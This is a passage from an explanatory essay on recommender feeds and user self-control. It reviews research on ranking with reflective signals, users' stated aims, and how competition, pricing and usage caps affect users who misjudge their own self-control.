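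The researchers tested their formula on data from about 70 million links shared on Facebook. Using 2017 data, they estimated the weights from one month's reactions and used them to rank the next month's links. At the time, Facebook gave emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" five times the weight of a like. The formula's weights produced more value, less misinformation and links to better websites than Facebook's weights or weights that ignored noise. However, the researchers defined value by how closely each reaction tracked the "love" reaction. The test is good evidence that allowing for noise helps a platform reach a chosen target, but pressing "love" can also be impulsive. The researchers suggest that a platform could measure value with surveys instead.

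### Asking users to put it in words

In all these methods, the company decides what counts as evidence of value. Users can also state their aims directly. Pinterest, for example, lets people choose the skin tone, hair pattern or body type they want to see first, according to Social Media Today. Language models let them make much freer requests, such as "films about food that aren't sentimental".

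Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, have a language model judge how well an item fits a user's request. Judging millions of items afresh for every request would be far too slow, so they collect 220,000 such judgements in advance and train a smaller system to imitate them. This system turns each item and each request into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so a new request needs only one quick computation. The match then becomes one more term in the ranking:

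score = usual engagement score + w × match with the request

The weight w matters because people may ask for things they then ignore, as the DVD renters put off their documentaries. Suppose the user from the example who was gambling or revising asks to learn more science. The lecture, popular science video and short clip have choice scores of 3.5, 6 and 6.5, and match her request by 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The clip comes first if w is below about 0.7, and the lecture, which she would ignore, comes first if w is above 12.5. For any value in between, the platform recommends the popular science video, which she both endorses and will watch.

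Carroll and colleagues had 19 users of the film site Letterboxd look for films for eight minutes with written requests and eight minutes without, using genre and decade filters both times. With written requests, people rated their satisfaction 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.9 without, and their control over the recommendations 5.4, compared with 4.4. They marked 16 per cent of the recommended films as interesting, compared with 14 per cent without written requests, but this difference could be due to chance. The participants were film enthusiasts who had come to choose a film, and they might not watch the films they marked as interesting. The underlying recommender used their film ratings, so the study also didn't test whether written requests can compete with a feed trained on impulsive viewing.

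People's first description of what they want is often a poor guide even to their own considered view, and a few good questions improve it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post that would help or spoil it. The others revised their descriptions themselves, with similar instructions. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed built from the interview, 29 per cent preferred the one built from their first description and 23 per cent were neutral. Those who revised their own descriptions were split almost evenly between the feeds built from their first and revised versions. Both feeds followed the person's stated wishes, so the comparison doesn't show whether either was better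 than a feed ranked by engagement.

Another option is to let people choose broad values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a psychological theory with 19 basic values, including caring, achievement and novelty. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post in people's own Twitter feeds, and the researchers reordered the feeds to match each person's priorities. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the reordered feed from the original without labels, though less reliably when they had combined several values. In 188 reordered feeds, only about 53 per cent of pairs of posts kept their original order, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two orders were unrelated.

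This shows that the engagement ranking had little to do with people's stated values, but many sensible ways of ordering posts might also be unrelated to the engagement ranking. People can also recognize that a feed matches their values without being glad they read it. Someone might choose "caring" because it is an admirable choice.

### Aims that change or get forgotten

People's aims change, but users seldom update their settings. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users adjust any ranking control other than following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on hiding like counts, in which 0.72 per cent of people turned the setting on themselves, but 35 per cent left it on when it was the default. Unchanged settings are therefore weak evidence that a user still wants what she asked for.

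*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension of the same name that asks people for their aims while they scroll YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users list what they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension occasionally asks whether the video on the screen fits the list. When fewer than 6 per cent of recent videos match one of the user's wishes, Compass searches for matching videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's recommender learns from the simulated behaviour. If that fails, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed.

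For ten days, eight people used Compass and seven used a version without the prompts or automatic corrections. Compass users revised their wishes 11.5 times each on average. The other group made one revision in total, and one member forgot about the tool. In the Compass group, 49 per cent of the videos were of the kind people had asked to see more of, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. The extension was designed to add such videos, so this mainly shows that it worked as intended. Compass users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance.

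Compass users also spent longer on the videos they had asked for than on the rest. These videos made up 49 per cent of their feeds but 59 per cent of their viewing time. However, their requests were fairly easy to follow through on, and included the Champions League, New York restaurants and the history of the Beatles. People who ask for lectures on statistics may behave more like the DVD renters.

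Constant prompting can also lead users to add wishes on impulse. Compass suggests new wishes partly from what a person has been watching, so someone who spent a week watching celebrity quarrels could be invited to ask for more of them. Users can accept with one click, at the moment when they are least likely to reflect. Asking them to confirm new wishes the next day would reduce this risk, but fewer people would bother.

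### What a company gives up

Even a good reflective signal has no effect if the company removes it when use falls. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and the benefits can take much longer to appear. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had recovered and risen after three months. Facebook removed many measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts than others after a month, but were less active after two years. A company deciding after two weeks would have made the wrong choice in both cases, even if its only goal was to increase use.

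Both examples use ratings of the content, not survey answers from users. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. Meta's later test is public, but it lasted only 14 days, and the company had chosen the survey question because its answers were linked to users returning. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent, a benefit to users that might never show up in retention figures.

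Companies can also measure use far more precisely than satisfaction. At the usual statistical standards, a platform needs about 6,300 survey answers from each group in an experiment to detect a change of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 to detect a change of 0.01. Most ranking changes have small effects on satisfaction, and a Facebook document called satisfaction measures "often too noisy" to guide everyday decisions. Managers therefore often have to weigh a definite loss of minutes against a gain in satisfaction that nobody can confirm. Keeping a random group of users on the old ranking for a year or more would help, because small effects add up and the company can survey the same people repeatedly.

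The essay *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that executives would give up a lot of engagement for more daily users, and would even accept fewer users for a while if they were confident of having more later. If so, long tests should persuade them to keep reflective signals that eventually bring people back. Such tests would not persuade a company to keep a signal that permanently reduces viewing without attracting anyone new. In the two-system model, shortening the overrun from nine items to four makes the user much better off, but she was already returning every time, so the company sells fewer adverts and gains no visits.

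## Whether competition protects users who misjudge their self-control

A company whose users keep coming back may have no reason to shorten their sessions, but a rival might. If people resent how late one app keeps them up, another company can attract them with a feed that stops when they meant to stop. On this optimistic view, users need a choice of apps more than they need a regulator or a better ranking signal.

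The argument works for users who know that they lapse. Suppose two video apps offer the woman with present bias the same early session, worth 1 to her, but only one of them locks at eleven. Without the lock, she goes on to watch a late hour that leaves her 4 worse off. If she is sophisticated, she values an evening at 1 on the app with the lock and at −3 on the other, so she chooses the lock. If she is naive, she expects to stop at eleven on either app and sees no use for the lock. The company without the lock also earns money from an extra hour of advertising each night, and it can spend some of that on better early videos. If these raise the value of the early session to 1.2, she picks the app without the lock, and each evening leaves her 2.8 worse off.

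### Charging for the lapse

Economists first worked out this logic for paid products. When customers underestimate how much they will use a product that is pleasant now but has downsides later, the company selling it to them profits most by charging a low fee to join and a high fee for use, preferably one that is due later.

Suppose one unit of well-being is worth $1, and a video service costs $30 a month per customer to run. The early sessions are worth $1 a night to a customer, or $30 a month. The company charges her $1.90 a night for watching after eleven and bills her at the end of the month. At eleven, the late hour is worth 6 − 0.5 × (10 + 1.90) = $0.05 to her, so she watches. At noon she ignores the charge because she doesn't expect to pay it. Over thirty nights, the charges come to $57.

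A company with no rivals could also charge her $30 to join, since she expects the service to be worth that much. It would make a profit of $57, and she would end the month $177 worse off. If rivals enter the market, they compete on the joining fee, the only price she looks at, until they are paying her $27 to join and nobody makes a profit. She expects to gain $57 and actually loses $120. Competition gives her the $57 the company would have made, but she still watches thirty late hours that each leave her $4 worse off. She would turn down a company that offered the service for $30 with a lock at eleven, although that would leave her no worse off than doing without the service.

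A company without rivals can further exploit a customer who misjudges her self-control. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019), in *Contract Design with Costly Convex Self-Control*, study a monopolist whose customers wrongly believe they have no self-control problem. If resisting temptation gets steadily harder as the temptation grows, the most profitable contract contains three offers. The first is sensible and priced at what it is worth, which persuades the customer to sign. The second is very tempting, and although nobody buys it, it makes the sensible offer harder to stick to later. The customer therefore buys the third, which falls between the other two and is priced above its value to her. In one version of the model, a little extra willpower doesn't help a customer who has very little, because the company sells her the same thing at the same price.

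### Why rivals don't warn her

A rival could tell a user what to expect. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson explain why this may not be profitable. They study buyers who overlook the cost of extras, such as ink for a printer. In one survey they cite, only 3 per cent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

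In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply, and guests who give no thought to extras spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service. The extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. Another chain, Transparent, charges $100 with free extras and warns everybody about Hilton's charges. Guests who heed the warning bring their own phones and take taxis, which costs them $10 in trouble, so they can stay at Hilton for a total of $90. The warning helps them and hurts Hilton, but wins Transparent no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

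The discount shrinks as more guests avoid the extras. If only half of them overlook the extras, Hilton's room costs $90, and a careful guest pays $100 including her trouble, the same as at Transparent. More generally, companies can keep hiding the extras as long as the share of customers who overlook them is greater than

cost of avoiding the extras / price of the extras

The woman in the video example could give her phone to her partner at eleven. If the trouble is as bad for her as losing 50 cents a night, or $15 a month, the threshold share of naive customers is 15/57, or about 26 per cent. Above that share, a woman who has learned about her own lapses does better on the exploitative service than on the honest one, because the naive customers pay for her discount.

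However, a user who knows about her own lapses may still lapse, unlike a hotel guest, who can easily avoid the phone charges once she knows about them. If the user had no easy way of stopping herself, she would switch to a service with a restrained feed, and that service would profit from warning her. Good time limits that are free to use may therefore make a restrained feed harder to sell, because people who want restraint can add it to a free feed.

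### When a small misjudgement costs a lot

Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study underestimated their phone use by only 4 per cent, but even a small error can be expensive if companies design their contracts around it. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models a borrower who repays a loan in two instalments. When the first is due, she gives the second only β times its proper weight, and she overestimates her β.

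Suppose a borrower's β is 0.5 and the burden of repaying a sum is half its square, so repaying 2 is four times as hard as repaying 1. If she knew her β, she would borrow 2 under the best contract and repay 1 in each of two periods. Her gain would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.

If she overestimates her β, competing lenders offer her a loan of 3 with two ways to repay it. She can pay 1.73 at the first date, a burden of 1.5, or pay 1 then and 2 later. She expects to pay 1.73 and so to gain 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. When the first date comes, the slower plan feels like a burden of 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, the same as paying at once, so the slightest extra reluctance to pay now leads her to choose it. Its real burden is 2.5, so she gains only 0.5, while the lender gets back exactly what it lent.

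She loses half of her gain even if she misjudges β by only 0.01. If she believes her β is 0.51, she expects the slower plan to feel like a burden of 1.52 and is sure she will refuse it. A lender who offered her the better contract would lose her business, because she would expect a gain of 1 from it and 1.5 from the other one.

Heidhues and Kőszegi show that if lenders must let people put off repaying a small amount for a small charge, borrowers who slightly overestimate their self-control avoid most of the resulting loss. American rules of 2008 and 2009 moved in this direction by restricting penalties on mortgages and credit cards. Opponents warned that people would be able to borrow less. People do borrow less in the model, but they had been borrowing too much.

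A small lapse can also lead to a large loss on a feed. Someone who gives in to one more episode may lose half an hour, or most of a night if the app autoplays the rest of the season. Having the app stop after each episode works like the restriction on lenders, because a small lapse then leads to only a small loss.

Exploitation also distorts who takes part in a market because, as Heidhues and Kőszegi (2015) point out, naive customers underestimate the total price. The woman in the video example joins a service she would be better off without, and competition on the joining fee will not keep her out.

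### Rivalry for time

Feeds are free to join, so companies compete on what the service is like. *Addictive Platforms*, by Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim, models companies that each choose only how addictive to make their service, denoted d. A user who spends time a on a service gets utility u(a, d). A higher d lowers her utility for any given amount of time but raises the utility she gains from an additional minute, so a more addictive service is less attractive to join and harder to stop using. The user sees each company's d, decides which services to join, and then divides her time among them. Each company earns in proportion to the time users spend on its service.

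The model fits a person whose planning side decides which apps to install and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. Ichihashi and Kim also apply it to personal data. A service that demands more data when people sign up takes away more of their privacy, but it can then personalize what it shows and keep them using it for longer.

In their illustration, u(a, d) = 1 − e^(−(a − d)), and each unit of time spent lowers the user's payoff by 0.5. The table compares a market with one company to a market with two, for a user with little free time and a user with more.

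| Free time | Companies | Addictiveness of each | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | Two | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

With 0.6 units of free time, the user would give a single company all of it even if d were 0, so the company gains nothing by raising d. With two companies, each can take time from the other by making its service slightly more addictive. Both raise d until she is about to drop one of them, and she ends up worse off with two services than with one.

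If a user has 1 unit of free time, a single company raises d to get all of it, until the service is barely worth joining. Two companies can't raise d that far, because she could drop one and spend her time on the other. In this example, competition hurts users with less than about 0.81 units of free time and helps those with more.

The effect of competition therefore depends largely on whether people have time to spare. Allcott and colleagues' participants moved about half of the minutes they saved under the limits to other apps on the same phone, which suggests that apps compete partly for a fixed amount of phone time. But platforms also take time from sleep and work, so neither half of the table describes the real market exactly.

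Addictiveness can also spread between companies. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which Instagram's rivals start serving more addictive content. The rivals' sessions get longer, but they attract fewer new sessions. Instagram's most profitable response is to become more addictive too, and the user ends up opening apps more often.

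Ichihashi and Kim find that if building addictive features is expensive enough, competition makes services more addictive however much time users have, and every company would earn more if all of them agreed to a limit. They compare users' attention to a common resource that companies overuse. An agreement to limit addictive features, for example by ending infinite scroll on every service at once, would help both users and companies, but competition authorities are usually suspicious of agreements between rivals.

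The users in this model know how addictive a service is before they join it, and their willingness to drop a service keeps two companies from raising d further in the lower half of the table. A naive user who believed every service had a d of 0 would join both and drop neither, so both companies could raise d without losing her.

### What a cap on use does

Some governments have limited how long people may play or scroll. Thailand barred young people from online games between 10 pm and 6 am in 2003, and South Korea passed a similar law in 2011. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a cap on use helps partly by changing what companies build. If a user has 1 unit of time and faces a single company, she would spend about 0.69 of it on the service if d were 0. Capping her use at that level leaves the company no reason to raise d, and her gain rises from 0 to 0.15.

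With two companies, capping her total time never brings d down to 0, because they still compete for shares of the remaining time. A cap of 0.6 raises her gain from 0.07 to 0.11. Limiting the time on each app separately works much better. If she has 1.39 units of time and no limits, she gains about 0.03. If she may spend at most 0.69 on each app, neither company can take time from the other, so both choose a d of 0 and she gains 0.31.

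Users could in principle set such limits themselves, but one person's limit has too little effect to change what a company builds. In the model, nobody sets a limit, although everyone would gain if everyone did. Real users do set limits, probably because they also want to stop themselves from using an app longer than they intended, a motive the model leaves out. These limits may protect the users who set them without making the apps any less addictive for others.

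### Advertising against subscriptions

Ichihashi and Kim find that if companies charge a fixed price to join and earn nothing from the time users spend, all of them set d to 0. Users aren't always better off as a result, although this is the usual argument for paying for a feed. Suppose a user has 1 unit of time and nothing better to do with it. She gains 0.48 from two subscription services, after paying for them, and 0.56 from two free, addictive ones. Because an addictive service is a good place to spend spare time, her threat to drop one service and move to the other is stronger, so each company has to leave her with a larger gain.

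Advertising can also lead a platform to invest less in its content. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), a platform can't tell keen users from lukewarm ones, so keen users keep part of the value they get. As adverts become more profitable, the platform wants to reach more people and has to leave keen users more of the gain from any improvement in quality. It therefore invests less in quality, and in one example its best choice of quality is zero once adverts are profitable enough.

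Companies can also profit through subscriptions when users overestimate their self-control. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Overestimating Self-Control*, followed 7,978 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.8 times a month on average. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that these members paid over $17 per expected visit, although they could have paid $10 a visit without a monthly contract. Some members may like having visits that cost nothing extra, but a company that charges a flat fee earns most from people who pay and stay away. A language app with a yearly subscription has the same incentive, while a free one funded by adverts needs learners to use it.

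An advert-free video subscription earns nothing directly from an extra hour of late-night viewing. Yet Netflix plays the next episode by default, which lengthens viewing. Presumably the company regards heavy viewing as a sign that a subscriber will renew. If so, a flat fee weakens the reason to lengthen sessions but doesn't remove it. Subscription services also periodically give people an occasion to decide whether to keep paying, which advert-funded feeds never do, though inattentive subscribers may let it pass.

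### When nobody wants to leave alone

Competition also fails to protect users if they stay on a service because others are there. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments about TikTok and Instagram in which college students' answers had real consequences. Economists usually measure a service's value by holding everyone else's use fixed, and by that measure both platforms made the students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off a platform while others use it, the estimate turned negative. Many active users would prefer that the platform didn't exist.

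Suppose a student is $5 worse off when she and all her friends use an app than when nobody does, but $25 worse off if she alone stays away, because she misses the plans her friends make there. She would want $20 to leave by herself, so a researcher who offered her money to quit would conclude that the app is worth $20 to her. Yet if the app shut down, she and her friends would each be $5 better off. The payments people demanded for giving up Facebook, reported earlier, also measure the loss from leaving alone, since everyone else stayed.

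So people can use a service every day, refuse money to leave it, and still be worse off because it exists. This can happen without any lapse of self-control, even to a student who scrolls exactly as long as she planned. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to luxury brands, which people may buy to avoid the low status of not owning them. College students probably depend on these two apps for their social lives more than most adults do, so the result may not apply to older users or to services that people use alone, such as video streaming.

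Because of the trap, a rival app needs more than a better feed to attract users. The student won't move to an app better suited to her plans if her friends stay where they are. Rivals would have a better chance if people could message friends on the old app from the new one, or if a whole school moved together.

### Why so few companies sell self-control

Sophisticated users should be willing to buy protection even if naive users don't want it, but the market for such products is small. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study would give up $4.20 to keep their time limits for three weeks, or about $73 a year. That is enough to support a business if many people feel the same way, but phones already include free limits.

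A company that sells commitment contracts earns more from customers who fail if it collects a penalty when they break their promise. Its incentives are then close to those of the lender whose borrowers overestimate their self-control. John argues that people can choose the wrong commitment for reasons besides present bias, such as overconfidence about their income, their attention or the chance of an unexpected setback.

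The small market, like weak demand for limits, is therefore poor evidence that people are happy with their use, and the free tools make it even weaker evidence.

### Where competition can be expected to help

Competition protects users best when they can join only one platform. In that case, Ichihashi and Kim note, competing companies would set d to 0, because they could not take time from a rival once the user had chosen. This condition rarely holds for feeds, because people can easily keep many apps on their phones. It may come closer to holding for subscriptions, since few people pay for many of them.

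Competition also helps when the features companies compete on make a service both more worth joining and more absorbing, as the funny presenter does for science videos. In a version of the model with such features, competition always improves quality.

Naive customers can learn, and competition protects them better if they learn quickly. In the video example, suppose everyone starts out naive and pays the late charge for three months before learning to avoid it. Over a year, the company collects at most 3 × $57 = $171 from each customer, so it can offer a discount of at most $171. A customer who understands the charges would go to 12 × $15 = $180 worth of trouble to avoid them all year. That is more than the discount, so an honest rival could win her by explaining how the charges work. If learning took six months, the discount could reach $342, and the exploitative service would win her instead.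 Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies invent new charges.

Companies could help users learn about their self-control faster by telling them, before they install an app, how long users like them meant to stay and how long they actually stayed. In a study by Carrera and colleagues, similar information made gym members warier of contracts they might fail to keep. A naive user who saw these figures would have a reason to prefer an app that locks at eleven, unless she thought she was an exception.
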